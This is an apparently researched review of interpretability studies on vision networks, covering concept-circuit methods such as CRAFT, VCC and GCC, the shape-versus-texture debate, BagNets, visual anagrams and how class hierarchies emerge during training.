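InceptionV1 also contains a circuit that works more like OR. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit takes positive input from both, so it responds to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

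A left-facing dog head is a kind of dog head, not a part of one. So within a few layers, the network both assembles heads from parts, such as snouts and fur, and merges kinds of head into a more general category. This shows that convolutional layers can build both part-whole and kind relations, though the steps between kinds here are much smaller than the step from "dog" to "animal".

For this circuit, the researchers did edit the network. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides give no numbers and no results for left-facing animals, which should be mostly unaffected if the network computes an OR over the two cases. Units for parts of the head also connect more directly to the later head units, bypassing the left and right pathways, so the later units may not depend entirely on either pathway.

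Reading circuits by hand is slow. According to Olah, after years of work on InceptionV1, the group understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units quite well by 2020, with much better coverage in the early layers than in the later ones where objects appear.

### CRAFT and the search for sub-concepts

Automated methods start from concepts spread over many units, so they don't need a person to interpret each unit first. CRAFT, one of these methods, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts a layer's activations into a table $A$, with one row per image or image fragment and one column per unit, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

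$$A \approx U W .$$

Each row of $W$ represents a concept as a pattern of activity across the units. Each entry of $U$ gives the amount of one concept in one image. The entries of $U$ and $W$ cannot be negative, so each image is a sum of concepts with nothing subtracted. This tends to make the concepts look like parts.

CRAFT first looks for concepts near the end of the network. In its recursive step, it takes the images in which a chosen concept is strongest and uses only those to look for concepts in an earlier layer. If the chosen concept is "wheel on a road", its sub-concepts in the earlier layer might be tyres, spokes and asphalt.

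Kowal and colleagues point out that CRAFT doesn't measure how much each sub-concept contributes to the concept above it. Without that measure, it's hard to tell whether the network builds one from the other. Asphalt would appear among the sub-concepts because it's in the same photographs as the wheels, even if the later concept doesn't depend on it. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) add in *Granular Concept Circuits* that CRAFT finds only concepts that the classifier uses directly, because it starts at the end of the network.

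### The Visual Concept Connectome, step by step

Kowal and colleagues designed the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) to supply the missing measure. The name comes from neuroscience, where a connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. Each VCC is a graph of how a network handles one class, such as "tow truck". Its nodes are concepts, and its edges are the contributions of earlier concepts to later ones.

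1. Choose the layers to study, and run 50 photographs of the class through the network.
2. At the last chosen layer, divide each photograph into segments by grouping positions with similar activations.
3. Move to the chosen layer before it and divide each of those segments further, using that layer's activations. Continue down to the earliest chosen layer.
4. Cut out each segment, blank everything around it, and run it through the network again, up to the layer where it was found. Blanking removes the influence of the surroundings.
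5. Within each layer, cluster the segments from all the photographs by their activations and drop small clusters. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
6. For each pair of concepts in an earlier and a later layer, calculate an edge weight.

Step 6 adapts the TCAV score from a class to a concept. Let $v$ be the concept vector of the earlier concept, at layer $j$, which a linear probe finds by separating the concept's segments from random images. Let $q$ be the centre of the later concept's cluster, at layer $l$. For a segment $x$ that belongs to the later concept, write $a$ for its activations at layer $j$, and $f_l(a)$ for the activations that the network computes from them at layer $l$. Then ask whether moving $a$ a tiny distance along $v$ would bring $f_l(a)$ closer to $q$:

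$$S(x) = -\nabla_a \lVert f_l(a) - q \rVert \cdot v .$$

The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments $M$ for which the answer is yes:

$$e = \frac{|\{x \in M : S(x) > 0\}|}{|M|} .$$

For example, suppose the later concept is "wheel on the road", with 50 segments, and the earlier one is "wheel". If strengthening "wheel" moves 41 of the 50 segments closer to the centre of "wheel on the road", the edge weight is 41/50 = 0.82. Like TCAV, Kowal and colleagues' method repeats the calculation with fresh sets of random images. It uses 20 sets and discards edges whose weights don't differ reliably from 0.5.

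The published version omits the minus sign in the first formula. As printed, a positive value would mean that the later activations move away from the concept, but the text describes movement towards it. The pseudocode in the supplement by Kowal and colleagues has a different discrepancy, because it counts only values of $S(x)$ above 1. Anyone reproducing the edge weights would need to check which version the code uses.

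### Twenty concepts narrowing to two

Kowal and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks and transformers. They built four-layer graphs for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and all-layer graphs for 10 classes. A four-layer graph took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while an all-layer graph took 36 hours.

In the all-layer graphs, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network. The branching factor, roughly the number of connections per concept, ranged from 5 to 15 over most of the network. Near the end, both numbers fell to about two, and the remaining concepts were typically the object and its background.

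The graph for "jay" in GoogLeNet illustrates the composition the method finds. Colours and bird parts in an early layer contribute to bird parts, tree branches and green leaves in a middle layer. These in turn contribute to two background concepts and two bird concepts in a late layer, with one bird concept for blue jays and the other for other kinds of jay. The edge from "blue jay" to the class "jay" is a kind link, the edges from bird parts to birds are part links, and the edge from "tree branch" to a bird concept is neither. The graph draws all of them as the same sort of line, so a person has to look at the pictures to tell them apart.

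The convolutional networks and the transformers differed mainly near the output. In the four-layer graphs, the convolutional networks' branching factor fell steadily with depth, while the transformers' stayed about the same until the last layer. The weights of the last edges, which connect concepts to the class score, varied more in the transformers. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this ability to weigh concepts differently could explain why transformers classify better, but they don't test the idea, and the two types of network differ in many other ways. In a comparison of two networks on one class, "tow truck", over half of the late concepts in a ResNet50 were background, compared with only one in MViT, a transformer.

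Kowal and colleagues compared two ResNet50s, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other with CLIP, a method that matches photographs to their captions. The average weight of the edges from the last concepts to the class was 0.92 in the ImageNet network and 0.63 in the CLIP network. Since both have the same convolutional design, the end of the hierarchy seems to depend partly on what the network was trained to do.

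### A tricycle with a hood

A VCC can also help find where a mistake began. Kowal and colleagues took a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet50 had classified as a rickshaw, and built a graph for each of the two classes. They cut the photograph into segments and checked which graph contained the concept closest to each segment's activations.

The segments showing the wheel and the handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts. From the second of the four layers onwards, most of the other segments, including the background and a collapsible hood, were closest to rickshaw concepts. The photograph also lacked some things that usually appear with tricycles, such as children. In a second case, the network had classified a church as a vault. The door matched a church concept, while the area around it matched vault concepts.

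A flat explanation could also have listed "hood" as important for "rickshaw". The graph also shows that the hood already resembled a rickshaw concept well before the final layer, which suggests where to look for the cause of the error but doesn't establish it. Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood and background may explain the error. The obvious next test would be to paint out the hood and see whether the network then outputs "tricycle".

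### How much of the graph comes from the method?

Step 3 cuts each layer's segments out of the segments in the layer above, so an earlier segment can never be larger than the later one that contains it. Segments would therefore grow with depth in any network. Kowal and colleagues present this growth as a check on the method, because it follows the growth of the receptive field. In VGG16, the average segment grew from 3.5% of the image in the first of four layers to 46.8% in the last. But segments also grew in ViT-b, from 10.0% to 54.1%, even though ViT-b is a transformer whose units can be influenced by the whole image at every layer. Some of that growth may reflect the network itself, since the distance over which a transformer's patches exchange information can also change with depth. But because the nesting would produce growth anyway, segment sizes are weak evidence of a part-whole hierarchy.

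The number of concepts also depends on the settings. The clustering in step 5 starts with 25 clusters per layer, so the peak of about 20 seems to reflect that limit more than a property of networks. The rule for dropping small clusters varies with the number of segments in a layer. The fall towards two concepts at the end is probably more meaningful, since the same 25 clusters were available there, but it also depends on how many segments the last layer yields.

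The edges don't follow from the nesting, because the method calculates them separately. But they share TCAV's main weakness. It counts the signs of effects and ignores their sizes, so the 0.82 in the example doesn't measure what fraction of "wheel on the road" comes from "wheel". An edge weight also describes only the effect of a tiny push, which may poorly predict what would happen if the wheels disappeared.

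Blanking the surroundings could also affect the concept vectors. The probe compares cut-out segments with whole random images, so the vector for "wheel" may partly encode blank surroundings. The later concept's examples have blank surroundings too, so pushing them in that direction might bring them closer to their centre for reasons unrelated to wheels. Comparing the wheel segments with cut-outs from random images would show whether this matters.

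Kowal and colleagues tested whether their concepts and edges are meaningful. They suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, by subtracting some of its direction from the activations, and the network's accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to the class in the graph tended to produce higher class scores when the network was given only their segments. Because suppressing a concept is an intervention, the first test is good evidence that the concepts affect classification. But both tests measure effects on the class, whereas the new claim in a VCC is about the edges between concepts. To test the edge from "wheel" to "wheel on the road", the researchers would need to suppress the first concept and measure the second.

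### Silencing neurons one at a time

Kwon and colleagues do almost exactly this, with single neurons in place of concept vectors. For a convolutional network, their neurons are channels. They object that the nodes of a VCC don't correspond to particular pieces of the network, so it's hard to say where a concept is. Their method, Granular Concept Circuits (GCC), starts from one photograph and a neuron whose response to it is in the top 1% across all images. It sets that neuron to zero and recalculates the next layer. If neuron $i$ in the next layer had activation $b_i$ before and $b_i'$ after, its sensitivity to the silenced neuron is

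$$s_i = \frac{\max(0,\, b_i - b_i')}{\sum_k \max(0,\, b_k - b_k')} .$$

If one neuron's activation falls from 5 to 3, and the falls across the layer add up to 8, its sensitivity is 2/8 = 0.25. Unlike the edge weight in a VCC, this sensitivity depends on the size of the effect.

GCC then compares the images that most strongly activate each of the two neurons, and keeps the connection only if the neurons share more of these images than average. The process repeats from each newly connected neuron until there are no more connections to add. A photograph usually has several circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, GCC found 17 in a ResNet50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

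The second condition is there because silencing a neuron can affect others that seem unrelated to it. But this condition could also remove the connections that matter most to a part-whole hierarchy. Suppose a wheel neuron responds most strongly to bicycles and wagons, and a car neuron to sports cars. Even if silencing the wheel neuron halves the car neuron's response, the two may share few top images, and GCC would leave out the connection.

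This may be why the published circuits mostly follow a single property as it becomes more specific. For a peacock, the circuit in ResNet50 begins with blue tones, continues with blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. For a cauliflower, a circuit in a vision transformer runs from round shapes to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. This is a hierarchical progression, as Kwon and colleagues call it, but it runs from general kinds to specific ones rather than from parts to wholes. A blue pattern on a decorative object is a kind of blue thing, so the later concept is lower in the kind hierarchy than the earlier one.

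Silencing one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that matter. If two neurons can each do the other's job, silencing either may have little effect. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this general limit and explain that testing every combination of neurons would take far too long. The method can miss inputs to an OR circuit for the same reason. For example, it would miss the left-facing head detector in any photograph of a right-facing dog.

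The same connections can also serve many classes. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* isolated a sparse circuit for each category and found that categories shared from under 1% to over 99% of their circuitry. A graph for a single class can't show this overlap, so a part detector that looks specific to tow trucks in one VCC may serve every vehicle.

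### Circuits in vision transformers

In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later layers read. A component in layer 9 can therefore take information directly from layer 2, so a diagram of how concepts are computed needs connections between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds its circuits from SAE features. To check whether a circuit is necessary, it replaces the circuit's features with their median values over the dataset. It is one of the few studies to test edges as well as nodes, measuring whether the connections reflect real causal influence. Circuits made of features were more compact than circuits made of neurons, as one would expect if a single neuron often represents several concepts.

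In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska and colleagues (2026) test sets of connections using activation patching. They take a photograph, cut out the object that defines its class, and fill the hole with plausible background. They then run the network on the altered photograph, but restore the values from the original along the connections in a candidate circuit. If the network's answer recovers, those connections carry enough information to produce it. They note that earlier circuit studies of vision models mostly identified important components without modelling the connections between them. Their components are attention heads, which move information between image patches, and the blocks that process each patch. Heads aren't concepts, so someone would still have to find out what each one detects before the circuit could count as a concept hierarchy.

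Researchers have applied the same approach to models that combine images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which imitate a layer's output using a small number of active features. Human experts then work out and annotate the circuits. The researchers set features to zero or to a high value in this modified model and inspect how its predictions change, so their results apply to the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate it faithfully.

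Nearly all of these studies intervene somewhere, but on different things:

| Study | What the researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, car circuit | Nothing; they read the weights | Weights from wheels and windows to the car unit |
| Olah, dog heads | Remove the right-facing head-and-neck detector | Classification of animals facing right |
| *Curve Circuits* | Write the circuit's weights by hand | Responses of the curve units |
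| Kowal and colleagues | Suppress concepts at four layers | Accuracy for the class |
| Kwon and colleagues | Silence one neuron | Responses of neurons in the next layer |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Replace a circuit's features with median values | Whether the circuit is necessary |
| Žukowska and colleagues | Restore original values along chosen connections | Whether the model's answer recovers |
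| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Set features to chosen values | Changes in predictions, judged by eye |

Most of the measurements in the right-hand column concern the network's final answer. They can show that a concept or connection matters for classification, but not what a later concept was computed from, because it might matter just as much if the network had computed it from something else. The curve studies and GCC change earlier units and measure later ones, so they come closest to testing whether later concepts are computed from earlier ones, but neither has tested this for a car and its wheels.

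## Does the network use how parts are arranged?

A network can compute "car" partly from wheels without being sensitive to where the wheels are. It might add up evidence for "car" from anywhere in a photograph, such as a tyre in one corner and shiny paint in another, and classify the photograph as a car once the total is high enough. This would be a much weaker hierarchy than the part-whole account describes, because nothing in the network would represent the car as a whole.

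### A face and its shuffled parts

Suppose a face detector gets evidence of 2 from each eye, 2 from the mouth and 1 from the nose, and outputs "face" if its score exceeds 5. Write $e_i$ for the evidence from part $i$. A summing detector adds up all the evidence. An arrangement detector counts a part only if it is in the expected place, so it multiplies each $e_i$ by $m_i$, which is 1 for a part in its place and 0 otherwise:

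$$\text{sum} = \sum_i e_i , \qquad \text{arrangement} = \sum_i e_i m_i .$$

| Picture | Summing detector | Arrangement detector |
|---|---|---|
| Face with its parts in place | 7 (face) | 7 (face) |
| Same parts shuffled, with only the nose in place | 7 (face) | 1 (not a face) |
| Five eyes, two of them where eyes belong | 10 (face) | 4 (not a face) |

Painting out one eye of the normal face lowers both scores by 2. Removing parts can therefore show that eyes matter, but researchers have to move the parts to tell the two detectors apart. Ordinary photographs don't separate the detectors, because the parts of a face are nearly always in place, so training on photographs could produce either one.

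### Classifying photographs from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can only sum. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which keeps the receptive fields small all the way to the last convolutional layer. They call the result a BagNet, and it works like this:

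1. Look at every square patch of a fixed width in the photograph, which is 224 pixels wide.
2. Turn each patch into 2,048 numbers, and use these to give the patch a score for every ImageNet class.
3. Average each class's scores over all the patches, and answer with the highest average.

The arrangement of edges within a patch can affect its score, but the average score doesn't depend on where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, just as five eyes score higher than a face in the table above.

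With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the photograph, the BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The patches with the most evidence were sometimes odd. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

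This means that high ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't show that a network assembles whole objects. Standard networks may still do more than add up evidence from small patches, so Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets directly. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method, which keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The method doesn't work for ResNets, so this result covers only VGG-16, an older design.

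They also covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. If the class score were a pure sum of contributions from separate patches, and covering one patch lowered it by 3 and covering another lowered it by 2, covering both would lower it by 5. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, so their outputs depend more on combinations of distant patches. This isn't evidence that they use how the patches are arranged, because a network that requires both a wheel and a windscreen, anywhere in the picture, would also depart from a pure sum.

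### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the part-whole account, which they call the shape hypothesis, on standard networks. The alternative is that textures, such as fur or skin, matter more than an object's overall shape.

They used style transfer, an image-editing technique, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories and showed them to people and four networks. The percentages below include only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

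| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the convolutional design itself doesn't force a preference for texture. Small patches weren't enough to classify the repainted images. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, compared with 79.0% for a normal ResNet-50.

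Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" in an unusual sense, to mean a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. A picture of many bottles side by side is therefore a bottle texture, and a network that labels it "bottle" may be recognising the shape of a small bottle.

### Was it a fair conflict?

Later studies found several problems with the cue-conflict images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up much more of the image than the shape did. They also point out that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons with silhouettes of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

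The objection about backgrounds has experimental support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and kept it on the object. Shape scores rose substantially across the 86 models tested, although neither the models nor the shapes had changed. An older experiment that confined textures to the object also found a weaker preference for texture. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability in 23 cases and the shape's label in 17. The shape's label had the higher probability in 14 of 20 cases for artefacts, such as a teapot, but in only 3 of 20 for animals. A later paper from the same group,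 *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this as classification by texture, which overstates the small margin.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the scoring in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape percentage as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When they allowed all of ImageNet's labels as answers, convolutional networks gave the shape's class for 4% of the images, the texture's class for 21%, and neither for about three quarters. People also had trouble with the textures. Their agreement about which object they saw was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 95.9% in the table may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't recognise.

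A network that follows one cue in a fair conflict may still be able to use the other. *Feature blindness* reports experiments in which a shape feature and a non-shape feature predicted the class equally well. The networks learned both and could classify above chance from either alone, but they followed the non-shape feature when the two conflicted.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut photographs into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the object's overall shape. In other tests they shuffled a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the altered photographs into 16 categories.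 The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

| | Nine pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

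Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance. Their results don't fully support the comparison with texture, because the smoothing and shuffling weren't equally severe. By their own measures, on a separate set of photographs, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them. The results are still hard to reconcile with a network that uses little besides texture, since shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact.

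But they don't support the part-whole account. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when nine pieces were in the wrong places, as a detector that sums recognisable parts would. Its accuracy dropped much further with 36 pieces, but that may be because the cuts broke the parts, not because the parts were misplaced. Those pieces are about 37 pixels wide, hardly wider than the largest BagNet patches, so the cuts go through many of the local shapes that even a BagNet uses.

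People kept 97% of their accuracy with nine shuffled pieces, even though they can see how parts are arranged. If a piece contains a dog's face, they don't need the rest of the dog to choose "dog" from 16 options. So a network that stays accurate after shuffling may also be sensitive to arrangement, but not need it for that task.

### Rearranged silhouettes

Silhouettes are a harder test because they have no texture or inner detail to identify a part. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) argued in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Baker and colleagues cite that paper's finding that networks recognised about 40% of silhouettes. They got a similar result with VGG-19, which had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 silhouettes. They suspected that the network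 was recognising pieces of the outline, such as the claw of a hammer, rather than the whole shape.

They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel and a violin, and changed each in two ways:

- They rearranged its parts, keeping most of the local curves but destroying the overall shape. The right label stayed in VGG-19's top five for five of the six. The sixth was a shirt, for which the network's guesses included "sweatshirt". People who saw the pictures for one second named only 23% of them correctly.
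- They kept the overall shape but gave the outline a jagged edge, like a saw. VGG-19 got none of the six right, and often answered with curly-haired dogs. People named 92% correctly.

The results for rearranged parts are good evidence that VGG-19 didn't need the parts to be in place. Arrangement had some effect, though, since the correct label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The comparison with people is uneven because the network had five guesses from a fixed list, while people wrote down one answer. Every person also noted that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their category, so some may have recognised the parts but declined to name the object.

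The jagged outlines show that the network depended on fine details of the contour, but not that it ignored arrangement. An arrangement detector that relies on smooth local curves to find the parts would also fail on a jagged outline. Baker and colleagues, however, interpret both results as evidence that the network lacks access to global shape. Neither result is strong evidence about networks in general, because the tests used only six objects, all chosen because one network got them right.

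### Same pieces, different animal

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a model can't pass by looking only at the individual pieces of a picture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. They call each pair of pictures a visual anagram. A model chooses from nine animals and gets credit only if it recognises both animals in a pair, so random guessing would succeed for about 1 pair in 81. A detector that sums the evidence from the 16 pieces would get the same total for both pictures, apart from small effects at the pieces' edges, so it would give the same answer twice and never get a pair right.

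The test had 72 pairs. The table converts some of the published percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Model | Training | Pairs right, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Class labels | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 12 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Class labels | 17 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Images without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with text | 56 |

The best models came close to human performance, which rules out a pure sum of local evidence as a general account of how vision models work. Even ResNet-50 did slightly better than such a sum could. Being a transformer wasn't enough to score well, because the ordinary ViT scored only slightly higher than ResNet-50. ImageNet accuracy didn't explain the differences either, since it was 76% for the ordinary ViT and 75% for SigLIP.

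Training on repainted images greatly increased the preference for shape in the cue-conflict test but hardly changed the anagram scores. Geirhos and colleagues presented this training as teaching a network to use shape. The anagram results suggest that it mostly teaches the network to ignore texture, or to use somewhat larger pieces.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the whole starts to matter more than the pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer, the early layers gave similar activations to two pictures made of the same pieces, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, activations for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the final layers it no longer mattered whether two pictures shared pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces still had the most similar activations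 even in the last layer. So the change from parts to wholes with depth, which people often attribute to convolutional networks, was much clearer in this transformer than in ResNet-50.

When the researchers restricted each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 to information from neighbours at most two patches away, the anagram score fell sharply. When they instead blocked those neighbours and left the distant patches, the score barely changed. This is causal evidence that the model recognises the animals by combining information from distant parts of the image.

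The anagrams also have limits. They look like paintings in black on a grey background, and large, varied training collections probably include more pictures like that than ImageNet's collection of photographs does, which may explain some of the gap between ResNet-50 and SigLIP. The pieces are also arbitrary squares rather than object parts such as ears and trunks. Doshi and colleagues say the test doesn't directly examine how models compose objects from parts, so a high score shows sensitivity to the whole layout but not a part-whole hierarchy.

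Convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement when the task depends on it. All faces have the same kinds of parts, so a network that tells people apart can't rely on finding eyes and a mouth. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested an Inception network and a ResNet, both trained on faces, and found that they detected changes to the layout of a face as well as to its features. The networks in the cue-conflict test had instead learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and a distinctive part is often enough to identify the class.

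### What an edge from "wheel" to "car" leaves out

Most of the evidence that earlier concepts contribute to later ones doesn't show how those concepts are arranged. To build their concept graphs, Kowal and colleagues average each segment's activations over all positions before clustering them. The centre of each concept's cluster therefore records what the layer responded to, but not where. The edge from "wheel" to "wheel on the road" shows that the first concept contributes to the second, but not that the wheel has to be above the asphalt.

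The car unit in InceptionV1 is better evidence of arrangement, since its weights favour wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. But in the cue-conflict test, 68.8% of the counted answers from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, matched the texture rather than the shape. These findings are compatible because a unit in the middle of the network can be sensitive to where the wheels are in the part of the image it covers, even if the final answer depends mostly on evidence that can be present without a whole car.

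Networks may also become less sensitive to layout in later stages. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) changed either the objects in a scene or their layout and measured the effect on four convolutional networks. Early stages responded more to changes in layout, and later stages responded more to changes in the objects. The study used whole scenes, so the result may not hold for the parts of a single object.

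For the car, a direct test would measure the car unit's activation and the class score on unaltered photographs, photographs with the wheels painted out, and photographs with the wheels moved to the roof. If moving the wheels lowered both measurements as much as removing them did, the network would depend on where the wheels are, whereas if moving them had no effect, it would depend only on their presence.

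## Do networks learn categories above their labels?

An ImageNet classifier learns from labels such as "husky" and "Persian cat", and has no output for "dog" or "animal". It might represent these categories anyway, because photographs of dogs have a lot in common. Researchers have looked for such categories in the mistakes networks make, the order in which they learn, and their activations.

### A husky is rarely mistaken for a teapot

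A confusion matrix is a table of how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) computed these tables for publicly available ImageNet networks and reordered the classes to put similar ones next to each other. More than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals, and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the mistakes had been random, two blocks of similar size would have held only about half of them. Most of the mistakes in each block fell into smaller blocks within it, and sorting the classes by WordNet produced the same pattern.

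Training treats "malamute" and "teapot" as equally wrong labels for a husky, so the networks weren't taught to prefer mistakes within a category. But this preference doesn't require an internal representation of "animal". A husky looks more like a malamute than a teapot, so a network that had learned only what each class looks like would make the same mistakes.

### Broad groups first

Alsallakh and colleagues also computed the table during training. The large blocks were already visible after AlexNet's first pass through the training photographs, so the network was separating natural things from man-made ones before it could tell most classes apart. Smaller groups appeared during the second pass. By the end of training, most remaining mistakes were between classes in the same narrow group, such as breeds of dog.

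They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of individual layers and checked whether the class it predicted, even if wrong, belonged to the right group. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, while separating narrow groups required deeper layers. The broader distinction became readable first, whereas "animal" should become readable after "husky" if later layers were always more abstract.

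This finding led Alsallakh and colleagues to add branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers during training. The first layer's branch sorted photographs into three broad groups, and later branches sorted them into progressively more groups. The share of photographs whose correct class wasn't among the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. They attribute the gain entirely to the hierarchy. But the branches also give early layers a more direct training signal, which could help by itself. Testing branches with arbitrary groups of classes would have distinguished between the two explanations.

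### A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation for why broad distinctions come first. They study a deep linear network, which has two sets of weights but never sets negative values to zero. Its input $x$ identifies an item, and its output $\hat y = W^2 W^1 x$ predicts the item's properties. Their example has four items, which the table below describes with seven properties:

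| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

What the network learns depends on the correlations between inputs and outputs, which this table gives up to a constant factor. A singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of distinctions:

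$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T} .$$

For each distinction $\alpha$, $v^\alpha$ gives each item's position on it, $u^\alpha$ gives the properties that go with it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the table the distinction accounts for. For the distinction between animals and plants, $v = \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Multiplying the table by this vector gives 0 for "grows", 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", and ½ or −½ for each of the other four properties. The length of the result is the singular value, $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 4 \times \tfrac14} = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. The canary and the salmon differ only in "flies" and "swims", and the singular value for that distinction is 1.

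Saxe and colleagues prove that if the weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each distinction separately. Its strength $a_\alpha$ grows from a small starting value $a^0_\alpha$ towards $s_\alpha$ along an S-shaped curve:

$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau} - 1 + s_\alpha/a^0_\alpha} .$$

Here $\tau$ sets the unit of time. If the starting value is $\epsilon$, learning is nearly complete after about $(\tau/s_\alpha)\ln(s_\alpha/\epsilon)$, so a distinction with a larger singular value takes less time. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the four distinctions work out as follows:

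| Distinction | Singular value | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 τ |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 4.6 τ |

At time 2τ, the network has learned 86% of the difference between animals and plants, but only 36% of the difference between the canary and the salmon. Its output for "moves" is 0.92 for both animals. Its output for "flies" is 0.64 for the canary, 0.28 for the salmon and 0.03 for the oak. The salmon's output is higher than the oak's because the network partly treats the salmon as a typical animal, and one of the two animals in its training data can fly.

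The network keeps the broad distinction after it has learned the details. After training, the cosine similarity between the canary's and the salmon's activations in the middle layer is 0.37, compared with 0.14 for the canary and the oak. Clustering these activations would separate the animals from the plants, although the network has no output for either category.
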